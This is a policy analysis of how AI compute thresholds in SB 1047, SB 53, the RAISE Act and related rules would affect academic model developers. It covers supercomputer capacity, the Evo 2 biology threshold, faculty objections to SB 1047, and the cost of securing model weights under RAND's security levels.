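| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 GH200s | 1.1 × 10^19 | 272 | 509 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | about 5,450 GH200s | 5.4 × 10^18 | 537 | 1,004 |

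Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second, would need about two weeks at 40%.

No academic group gets a whole supercomputer for months. El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons research. The Apertus team trained on Alps, where it shared a reservation with related projects. The reservation grew from about 150 to 600 nodes of four chips each. For about two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so the Apertus runs continued only at night and on weekends. The 70-billion-weight model used 512 nodes, or 2,048 chips. Running without interruption at the speed of the model's main training stage, those chips would have needed about six years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

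An academic run above the American threshold would therefore need a political decision to give one project most of a national supercomputer for much of a year. The machine's managers would know well in advance that the project might be covered, because they would have to turn away other scientists to make room for it.

None of the machines in the same table would have met SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster, which required a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. El Capitan comes closest, at 44% of that figure. The bill did not name a number format, but even with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of these chips, El Capitan reaches only about 88%.

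The next generation of machines at the US national laboratories will pass that figure. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a 100,000-chip Blackwell system that Nvidia and Oracle will help build for Argonne National Laboratory. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, its capacity would be 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. This fits the 1.9-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured in the leading public machines. From El Capitan's level in March 2025, that rate reaches 10^20 FLOP per second in about 15 months. If a future bill revives the duties for cluster operators at the old threshold, a government laboratory that hosts academic users could fall within the definition, depending on whether a public body counts as a "person".

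### The academic share of compute

Most university researchers work far below the scale of Apertus. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that academics with any access to accelerators typically have between one and eight. Harvard had announced a purchase of 384 H100s, the University of Texas at Austin 600 and Princeton 300. The week Princeton announced its purchase, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The brief puts companies' advantage over universities at more than a thousandfold.

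Those purchases can be set against the thresholds with the same formula, again at 40% utilisation.

| Accelerators | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, the top of the typical range | 1 year | 99 years | 990 years |
| 384 H100s, Harvard's purchase | 8 days | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 600 H100s, UT Austin's purchase | 5 days | 1.3 years | 13 years |

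Any of the three universities could cross the EU's lowest threshold in under two weeks with its own equipment, but none could plausibly reach the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The universities bought this equipment in 2023 and 2024, and the top chips have become about two and a half times faster since then. But even a university with ten times as many H100s as UT Austin would need more than a year to reach the US threshold.

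Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80% over the same period, with the remainder in joint ownership. The performance of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones, so the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

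The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and adding one machine can noticeably change the shares. It probably overstates the public share, because governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do. The "public" category also includes national laboratories, so the share that universities own must be smaller than 15%.

Academics can train larger models than their own chips would allow, because they also use companies' machines. In the clearest case, Evo 2, NVIDIA co-developed the model and gave the scientists access to 2,000 H100s through a commercial cloud, more than three times as many as UT Austin bought. A donor with enough chips could take a nonprofit lab over a compute threshold that it could never afford to reach alone.

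Without such a gift, an academic developer might reach 10^26 FLOP around September 2028. That date assumes that the largest run in the table above keeps growing from Apertus at the rate it grew between BLOOM in July 2022 and the first Apertus in September 2025, which was about 17-fold in total, or 2.5-fold a year. If academic runs grew only as fast as the leading public machines, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in late 2029. The 2.5-fold rate is weak evidence because it comes from only two runs, and the most recent growth is slower than either forecast assumes. Apertus 1.5 added only about a sixth to its predecessor's compute in thirteen months.

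Compute for the largest commercial training runs is growing much faster, by four to five times a year according to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues. Unless legislators raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold first, an academic developer that crosses it in 2028 or 2029 would probably do so with a model well behind the frontier by then.

### The biology threshold and Evo 2

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set one threshold low enough for a nonprofit lab to pass. Its reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins. Developers above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their cybersecurity, their tests for dangerous capabilities and other safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

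A university had helped to train a model above the lower threshold before the order existed. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies it as xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. Its training run used 768 A100s in the first half of 2023 and took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other biological models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

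Evo 2 was larger still. The approximation puts it at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the threshold of 10^23. That figure may be less accurate because the model is not a plain transformer, but the hardware used also shows that it passed the threshold. According to NVIDIA, the training used 2,048 H100s, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that it lasted several months. Those chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in about a day and a half at 40% utilisation, or in about two weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and calls it the most that anyone had used for a biology model.

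A smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Whether its developer had to report it would have depended on how the developer counted compute. Six FLOP per weight per token gives 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, exactly on the threshold. A multiplier of five would put the model below the threshold, and eight would put it above.

It is unclear whether Arc had to report the larger model to the government. The timing suggests it did. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* dates the announcement to February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, so most of the training must have taken place while the order was in force. But the order addressed "companies", and Arc is a nonprofit. Several core contributors worked at Nvidia, which is a company, but the order did not say who should report a jointly built model. It also did not require reports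 to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone filed one.

The case also shows that compute is a limited measure of biological danger. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) out of the training data. In their tests, the model's predictions for proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with the proteins' measured fitness. Evo 2's status under the 10^23 threshold would have been the same if the team had included those viruses. However, Evo 2's weights are open, so someone else could fine-tune it on the missing genomes with a small fraction of the original compute.

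Epoch AI noticed that the low threshold left a gap because it applied only to "primarily" biological data. A general language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have included every known protein sequence as a small part of its training data without having to be reported. A university biology group could therefore have been covered while a company using a hundred times as much compute was not.

California, New York and Illinois adopted the order's 10^26 FLOP threshold but not its lower one for biology. The EU's 10^23 threshold probably doesn't cover Evo 2 either, since the Commission's guidelines apply it to models that generate text, speech, images or video. At $2 per accelerator-hour, 10^23 FLOP on H100s costs about $140,000, which an ordinary research grant can cover. If legislators restored the biology threshold at its old level, university laboratories would be among the first developers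 it covered.

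## What faculty objected to in the SB 1047 debate, and the replies

When California's legislature debated SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, the largest known academic training runs used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the bill's threshold. Many professors still opposed the bill. Some of their objections were about the direct burden of having to comply, either immediately or within a few years. Most were about an indirect burden, because they expected the bill to change what companies did with their models in ways that would hurt university researchers who use those models but never train anything near the threshold.

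### Who wrote, and which draft was in print

The best-known objection appeared in Fortune on 6 August 2024. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, predicted a "death knell to academic AI". The same week, faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement opposing the bill, as did postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, published extracts from the statement.

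Organisations that publish or depend on open-weight models also wrote about the bill. In May the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and several universities, issued *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 8 August. EleutherAI is a nonprofit lab that has trained open-weight models, so it could see itself as a developer under the bill as well as a user of other people's models.

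*Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) had 228 signatures by mid-September. Ion Stoica, who directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, headed the list. Only about twenty signers gave a university affiliation, and most of the others were founders, engineers and investors. Some of the professors also had commercial interests. Stoica and another Berkeley signer, Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks, which publishes open-weight models, and Yann LeCun of New York University was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

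Other professors supported the bill. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the founders of modern machine learning, Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley, Stoica's university. A larger group then signed Russell, Yu and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024). That letter came out in the week before 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Its signers were therefore defending the final text, whereas Li had criticised the June version.

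The dates matter because legislators kept rewriting the passages that people objected to.

| Date in 2024 | Critics | Wording at issue | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI Alliance | Coverage of models with performance similar to a 10^26 FLOP model; shutdown of all derivative models | June amendments dropped the performance test and limited shutdown to derivatives the developer controls |
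| 6 August | Li | Shutdown of models that others have downloaded | The June text already excluded it |
| Early August | Researchers at seven UC campuses, Stanford and USC | Assessment of dangerous capabilities | The final bill kept it |
| 8 August | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | "Reasonable assurance" of safety; a state division that sets thresholds | August amendments substituted "reasonable care" and gave the thresholds to another agency |
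| September | Stoica and colleagues | The final text's effect on open models | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |

Some critics were slow to notice the changes. In its August summary, CalChamber still wrote that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, though the Assembly's privacy committee had moved in June to remove the exemption based on that determination.

### Whether academics would have to comply

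The case for a direct burden was strongest in the spring, when a cheap model could have come under the bill by performing well on benchmarks. The AI Alliance pointed out that the draft did not define those benchmarks. Wiener (2024) partly agreed. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May, he acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the wording could burden academic researchers and small developers. He promised to look for changes so that only developers spending enough to train a frontier model from scratch would face new requirements. The June amendment largely fulfilled that promise by covering a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million.

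Two months later, Li described the threshold as a certain amount of compute "or" a cost of $100 million, though by then a model had to meet both tests. She granted that academic models fell below it, but worried that universities would come under the bill if governments shifted investment toward the public sector. She had urged President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" on AI education and research, so she was hoping for the same investment that would bring universities under the bill.

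Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, answered Li in an open letter. He wrote that companies that could afford a $100 million training run were not exactly "little tech". This responds to Li's claim about start-ups but doesn't cover a university with large amounts of publicly funded compute.

Training one model with 10^26 FLOP within a year would take roughly 7,900 H100s at 40% utilisation, thirteen times as many as the University of Texas at Austin bought. Li was right about how the bill would have treated a successful moonshot, but it would have had to be a very large one, and a project of that size could have included the cost of compliance in its budget.

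Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected startups, researchers and academic institutions to pass the compute threshold "in a short time". More than two years later, no academic institution is known to have come within a factor of ten of it. The three organisations asked the state to update its criteria regularly, in consultation with academics and open-source developers, and to release models from the rules once they proved harmless. The June text already required yearly updates from 2027, so the organisations would have gained a guaranteed say in them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similarly suggested that in five years it might make no sense to test 10^26 FLOP models rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed.

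Only one of the professors who commented on the veto letter raised university budgets. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, warned that the bill would divert resources from "core academic programs" at UC campuses. He did not explain how. No UC campus was close to training a covered model, and the university, as a public body, might not have counted as a "person" under the bill. The bill involved the university most directly through CalCompute, the proposed public cluster. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that amendments had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" by late August. Such a study takes staff time, but it seems unlikely to drain a campus's resources.

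### Whether companies would keep their weights private

Most of the academic opposition rested on a prediction that companies would stop publishing their models' weights. A developer that publishes weights cannot supervise or recall the altered copies that others make. If the law may hold the developer responsible for those copies, it can protect itself by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, where it sees each request and can cut off a user. University researchers would then lose access to the weights, even though the law placed no duty on them.

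Some research requires a model's weights. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, so they need access to those calculations. Researchers testing whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning must be able to fine-tune it as an attacker would. Downloaded copies also keep experiments repeatable, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model it serves online. Li also asked how universities would train the next generation if students had no access to suitable models.

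Professors who signed the veto letter predicted that the bill would harm open-source AI. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that it would "kill open-source development of models", which research needs, including research on AI safety. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked Newsom not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Stoica's forecast of "a more dangerous, less safe world". The AI Alliance argued that public weights improve safety because outsiders can find a model's vulnerabilities and developers can fix them. Advocacy groups had made a more careful claim in June, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*. They accepted that the bill would ban no existing open-source model, but warned that open-source models near the frontier would gradually be phased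 out.

Some of the best evidence for the prediction came from an Assembly committee that backed the bill. The June text made the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute in the threshold. The committee's analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range. They cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, but warned that these might be unreliable. OpenAI said its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts took to be about 200,000 tokens. By these estimates, that is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. The committee kept the threshold for the time being and gave the new state division power to change it.

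Supporters answered that the developer's responsibility had limits. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to critics in Congress, the bill's defenders noted that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility from the original developer. This does little for the objection, because the committee's figures suggest that harmful fine-tuning could be very cheap. (The final text may have left cheap fine-tunes out altogether, through what looks like a drafting error, but nobody on either side seems to have relied on that.)

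Russell and colleagues replied in more detail that a developer would have owed damages only if its model caused or materially enabled a critical harm as the bill defined it. The model also had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds, the developer had to have failed to take reasonable care, and the attacker had to have been unable to do as well with a search engine or a weaker model.

Although many of them worked with open-weight models every day, they wrote that the bill might make developers "think more carefully about releasing models" and that this "would not be a bad thing", since nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. They compared withholding weights to decisions in other fields, where researchers sometimes conclude that a line of work carries more risk than benefit. Professors on both sides expected at least some pressure against releasing weights. They disagreed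 about how strong it would be and whether the models that academics lost would have been dangerous enough to justify losing them.

The loss can be roughly estimated from the size of a model that would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A plain language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, would need about 1.1 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a copy takes up 2.2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes about 28 of them, and academics who have accelerators at all typically have between one and eight. They could use a compressed copy or borrow a bigger machine. Most everyday university work uses much smaller models, which the bill would not have covered. The estimate's weakness is that a developer can reach the threshold with a smaller model by training it longer or adding a lot of reinforcement learning. The researchers with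 the most to lose were those who study the most capable models, including many of the people working on safety.

The bill's effect on researchers in California also depended on its reach outside the state. House Science Committee Democrats told the Assembly's Speaker that the bill could not stop developers from publishing altered models in another state, from which Californians could download them. If that is right, researchers in California would have lost less than Li feared. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, so a large company could escape it only by giving up the Californian market. On their reading, the developers that could still publish weights without complying would mostly have been foreign ones with no business in the state.

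### Shutdown and the copies already downloaded

Li also argued that the "kill switch" would hurt open models, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they thought someone might delete it.

The bill used the term "full shutdown", and its early June definition gave grounds for this worry. A full shutdown meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on any machine in the custody of the original developer or a cluster operator. A research group running an altered open-weight model on a large rented cluster could have read that as a threat to its work. The draft made an exception for models obtained under a standard licence without negotiation, but CalChamber complained that the exception was needlessly hard to interpret.

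Li was mistaken about the bill's text as it stood in August. The committee's June amendments had narrowed the definition to training, the covered model itself, and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, the duty did not cover a copy on a student's computer. Wiener had written in May that the requirement ended once a developer released the weights, and Marcus made the same point to Li in August.

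None of these replies addressed a more limited risk. The June text allowed the Attorney General to respond to a harm or an imminent threat by asking a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights. An order against the developer would not have erased others' copies, but it could have taken the model off the public download page. Groups that had not yet downloaded it would then have lost access to the standard copy they needed to check earlier results.

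The AI Alliance said in a later statement that the concerns it had raised in May remained, though legislators had by then met some of its requests. It had asked them to limit developers' duties to what developers control, and the June text did this for shutdown. It had also asked them to add exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill, which they never did.

### Whether anyone could test for the risks

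The researchers at the UC campuses also attacked the bill's scientific basis. CalChamber quotes their complaint about the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, similarly told Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. Democrats on the committee later wrote that specialists disagreed even about scope and definitions.

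The June text required a developer to identify tests sufficient to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. If no validated test existed, a university with a covered model could not have known whether it had complied. A company facing the same uncertainty might have kept its weights private to be safe, leaving academics without access to them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face objected that the draft's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

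The August amendments replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", the familiar standard of negligence law. Wiener had argued in May that California law already required developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would clarify an existing duty. Russell and colleagues thought immature tests were no reason to wait. They said that companies had already promised at the Seoul AI Summit that May to assess their models for severe risks, and that liability would encourage research into better methods. Bengio (2024) wrote in Fortune that turning such promises into law would level the playing field between companies.

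Russell and colleagues also favoured the bill because it prescribed no particular method, which would let practice improve. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in his comment on the veto letter that safety practice would instead stop improving, because developers would have to guess what a court would call reasonable and the safest guess would be to copy everyone else.

The critics had the stronger argument on the scientific question. A company's promise to run a test is not evidence that the test predicts anything, and the supporters' letter offers no such evidence. Its signers were instead addressing whether developers should have to do their best with imperfect tools. One can accept the critics' view of the tests and still support that requirement, as people do in other immature safety sciences. But a small academic team would then have had to deal with the uncertainty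 without a company's lawyers.

### Open weights and the critics since the veto

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody could check the predictions about it. SB 53 is only a weak test of them, because it lacks most of the provisions that professors thought would push companies to withhold weights. It has no shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a risky model, and it does not make developers pay damages for what others do with their models. It requires the same transparency report for open and closed models.

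Companies also had reasons to keep weights private before SB 53. A company that gives its weights away lets competitors sell access to its model. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Until then, Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights. But in August 2025, with SB 53 before the legislature, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. It has not been established whether the law has since led any company to withhold weights, and because its duties are so light, its effect would be hard to separate from the existing commercial and safety motives.

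SB 53 gives companies much less reason than SB 1047 did to withhold the models that academic researchers use. But it would cover a university that one day trained a 10^26 FLOP model for less than $100 million, which SB 1047 would not have done.

Among the critics, Li changed most clearly. She had ended her Fortune article by offering to work with Wiener. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked her to help lead the working group on frontier models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean. Wiener's office presented the group's June 2025 report as background to SB 53. Li's role shows that she was willing to help design rules for frontier developers, but not that she endorsed the bill.

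In April 2025 a group of other scholars signed Fathom's *Open Letter* (2025) supporting SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on voluntary testing. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that lighter proposals like this were winning over opponents of SB 1047. Those opponents seem to have objected to compulsion or the size of the burden. Their support for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence that they would accept SB 53, which is compulsory, and in New York universities joined a campaign against the RAISE Act. Neither Stoica nor the UC signers as a group are known to have taken a public position on SB 53.

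## The cost of securing a model's weights

A university that trained a model above a state's compute threshold would have to consider theft of the model's weights as well as their publication. No academic developer is known to be covered yet, so no one has measured what protecting the weights would cost on a campus. The closest evidence is a security scale written for AI companies and what universities already pay to protect defence and medical data.

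### What the laws ask for

California's SB 1047 would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began. These would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these threats as adversaries with enough skill and money to attack by several routes, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, and to keep long-term access to an organisation's systems. The term usually refers to groups working for states.

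The word "appropriate" would have let a university argue that its model needed less protection. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal a model that is well behind the frontier, especially if it can download a better one. But the university would have had to choose its protections before training, without knowing how capable the model would be.

The newer state laws set no minimum level of protection. According to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, New York's law requires a large frontier developer to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", and then to do what it described. The developer may redact details if disclosing them would weaken its security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. California's SB 53 has a similar requirement. A nonprofit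 lab below the revenue threshold would not have to provide a description in either state.

A university in the large tier could therefore describe the security it already had. A thin description would be awkward, though, because the word "internal" means the plan would have to cover the university's own staff and students, and defending against insiders sharply raises the cost.

### Five levels of security

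The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty security and AI specialists and proposed five security levels for frontier model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act adopts them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Security team |
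|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, access logs, multifactor login | May be one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, interfaces that hinder copying, background checks, caps on access | 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger |
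| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | About 100 people |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards | At least that of SL4 |

Based on the staffing figures, and assuming each person costs $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, an SL3 team would cost $4.8 million a year and an SL4 team $20 million. These are rough lower bounds on the total cost because they exclude hardware, buildings and outside testers.

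SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats corresponds most closely to SL4, the first level designed to withstand state groups. But RAND's experts disagreed about how much security that requires. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but those levels are designed for weaker attackers, so a court deciding whether a university's protections against a state were "reasonable" would have had no expert consensus to rely on.

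From SL3 upwards, security changes how people do research, because even authorised researchers cannot read the weights directly. In one of RAND's options, they upload code to a secure server that may send out less than 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. A model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold is expected to have roughly 1.1 trillion weights. At four bits per weight, the compressed size RAND advises assuming, it would take up 550 gigabytes. The limit would let out about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.6% of the model.

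Interpretability researchers would run into this limit quickly. If one layer of the model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for each token, the server could send out that layer's results for only 20 tokens an hour. Researchers could analyze the results on the server and take away only a summary, but they would need new tools. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software needs full access to the weights and so does not comply with any of its SL3 options. An isolated room, where people work freely but cannot bring in or remove devices, would suit such research better, but RAND warns that it costs more and is harder to scale.

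RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, so a university that rented its accelerators would need a specialised arrangement. It judged SL5 impossible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They include shielded racks, facilities modelled on government rooms for classified information, and hardware features that chip makers need years to develop. Each secure enclave, the isolated area that holds the weights, would have to be in a single facility, and according to the draft, training across several sites might prove infeasible. This would be a serious obstacle for universities that wanted to pool their machines.

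Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary technology, which suggests that no single university could develop it alone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a more limited design that relies on proven technology, but it is meant for running finished models. Its fixed software and restricted access would suit few research groups.

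Companies may not meet the higher levels themselves. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that developers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which falls short of SL2.

### What universities pay to protect other sensitive data

The closest existing duty comes from defence research. NIST SP 800-171, from the US standards agency, sets 110 security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. According to EDUCAUSE's *NIST SP 800-171 Overview*, the Defense Department made it the standard for contractors' systems in 2015. The department is now phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors comply. According to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, CMMC Level 1 covers basic precautions, Level 2 matches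 NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds protections for more sensitive data. RAND's SL3 includes the NIST requirements and the measures planned for CMMC Level 3, so the cost of meeting them is a partial guide to the cost of SL3.

In COGR's *Cybersecurity Implementation and Updates from the University Perspective* (2025), the University of Pittsburgh estimates that Level 2 certification costs $320,185, including consultants, the outside assessor and staff time. Creating and maintaining a secure cloud environment adds $478,000, for a first-year total of $798,185. Most of the expense is recurring, since the five-year estimate is $3,287,000, or an average of about $622,000 for each year after the first.

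The first-year cost is less than 0.1 per cent of the $1.2 billion Pittsburgh spent on research in fiscal 2024. But the environment is designed for sensitive research data, and its users pay separately for computing time and extra software. The university also paused work involving this kind of information in 2024 while it arranged a central solution, and it did not expect to begin the certification process until December 2025. A similar delay before a training run could cause an academic team to lose its time on a supercomputer.

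The Defense Department's official estimates look lower. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 certification would cost a little over $100,000 for each three-year cycle. That figure leaves out the cost of the controls, because contractors were already required to have them.

For Level 3 the department did estimate engineering costs. Jivoo, a company that sells CMMC preparation, gives figures that match the department's 2023 proposal: $2.7 million up front and $490,000 a year for a small organisation, and $21.1 million up front and $4.1 million a year for a larger one. The larger organisation's yearly figure is roughly in line with the $4.8 million estimated above for an SL3 team, though the two cover different things. A university is a large organisation, but a small, well-separated project within one might cost less than the larger figures.

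The other close comparison is genomic data. Since January 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required researchers who use its controlled-access human genomic data to attest that their systems meet NIST SP 800-171. No published figure isolates what universities have spent to comply. Because of the rule, some universities without defence contracts already need compliant systems, which would reduce the additional cost of securing weights.

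How much an existing secure environment would reduce the cost depends on the hardware inside it. The one at Johns Hopkins, which met the NIST standard in May 2025, includes 64 H100s and 144 rented H200s, which have about the same computing speed. At 40% utilisation, those 208 accelerators would need about 38 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. To finish within a year, the university would have to extend the protected area to nearly 8,000 accelerators. Its existing policies and staff would help, but it would have to secure a new cluster.

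### Where campus practice gets in the way

Academic clusters are built to be shared, but under SL3 the machines that hold the weights may not also run less secure applications or serve other organisations. The reservation that the Apertus team shared with related projects would break that rule unless the supercomputing centre separated the projects. A dedicated cluster also cannot run other people's jobs when it would otherwise be idle. If a tenth of the paid time went unused, a run needing $56 million of compute would cost about $62 million.

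Restricting people's access to the weights is harder than isolating the machines that hold them. Under RAND's SL3, at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a rate-limited server, at most 50 could work in an isolated room with direct access, and at most 20 could make copies. All employees would need background checks, and those with access to the weights would need extensive screening every six months. A university would have to apply these rules to doctoral students who are only partly employees and to visitors employed by other institutions.

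None of these measures excludes people by nationality, but checks take longer for someone who has lived in several countries, and a visiting student might leave before the check was complete. Pittsburgh's policy is to support open research, and it approves restricted projects through a formal exceptions process. A project with secured weights would probably need such an exception, and its students might have to wait to publish.

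Physical security is also difficult for universities. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, and for frequent sweeps for intruders. A modern data centre can meet these requirements, but the University of Virginia lists public buildings and shared rooms among its difficulties with CMMC Level 1, a much less demanding standard.

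Virginia's other problems are deciding how many computing environments to include, which equipment counts, and whether the academic side or the hospital is in charge. In October 2025 it considered itself about 95% ready for Level 2 but had not yet determined its readiness for Level 1. Level 1 can be harder to assess because the ordinary contract information it covers may be on machines all over campus, while Level 2 data can sit in one protected environment.

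Perlowski (2025), in *CIO Perspectives on Research Data Security and CMMC Compliance*, reports that university technology chiefs thought the change had to be cultural as well as technical and extend beyond IT departments. Johns Hopkins, which has 11 schools and divisions, limited the change's reach by leaving systems run by individual schools and departments outside the certified environment.

The boundary also affects staffing. If the "organisation" in RAND's SL3 benchmark is a project of 60 people, the minimum is 24 security staff. If it is the whole university, 5% of full-time faculty alone is 185 people at Johns Hopkins (of 3,700) and 267 at Pittsburgh (of 5,333). A university would have strong reason to draw the boundary tightly, which is feasible for weights because they are a set of files.

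Know-how would be much harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Researchers who teach and publish their methods could hardly keep them secret. Fortunately for universities, the state laws' security provisions concern weights.

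### The shutdown capability

SB 1047 would also have required that, before training began, a developer be able to promptly shut down everything it controlled. The developer would have had to describe in detail when it would do this and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

No published estimate of this duty's cost is known. The technical part looks cheap for a university, because a team can already cancel its own jobs on a cluster and close its own website. Most of the work would be keeping an inventory of copies, having someone with the authority to act available at night, and testing the procedure. A team using a national supercomputer would also need an agreement with the centre's operators. Members of a consortium might each hold a copy, so they would have to agree in advance who could order the others to stop.

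A shutdown could cost more than preparing for one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour each costs $20,000 an hour even when idle, so a false alarm that stopped training for a day would waste $480,000, plus any work since the last saved checkpoint. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes a shutdown duty.

### When the lab plans to publish the weights

Most of the academic and nonprofit developers closest to the thresholds publish their weights. RAND says that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the model is public. New York's duty likewise covers only unreleased weights. An open-weight lab's high security costs therefore fall between the start of training and the day of release.

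If a lab spends six months preparing, ten months training and two months testing, an SL3 team would cost $7.2 million over those 18 months, assuming $200,000 per person. After release, the lab would still need to guard unreleased models, such as a successor in training or a version without safety training. It would also want to stop anyone from replacing the public files with altered ones, but digital signatures can do much of that cheaply.

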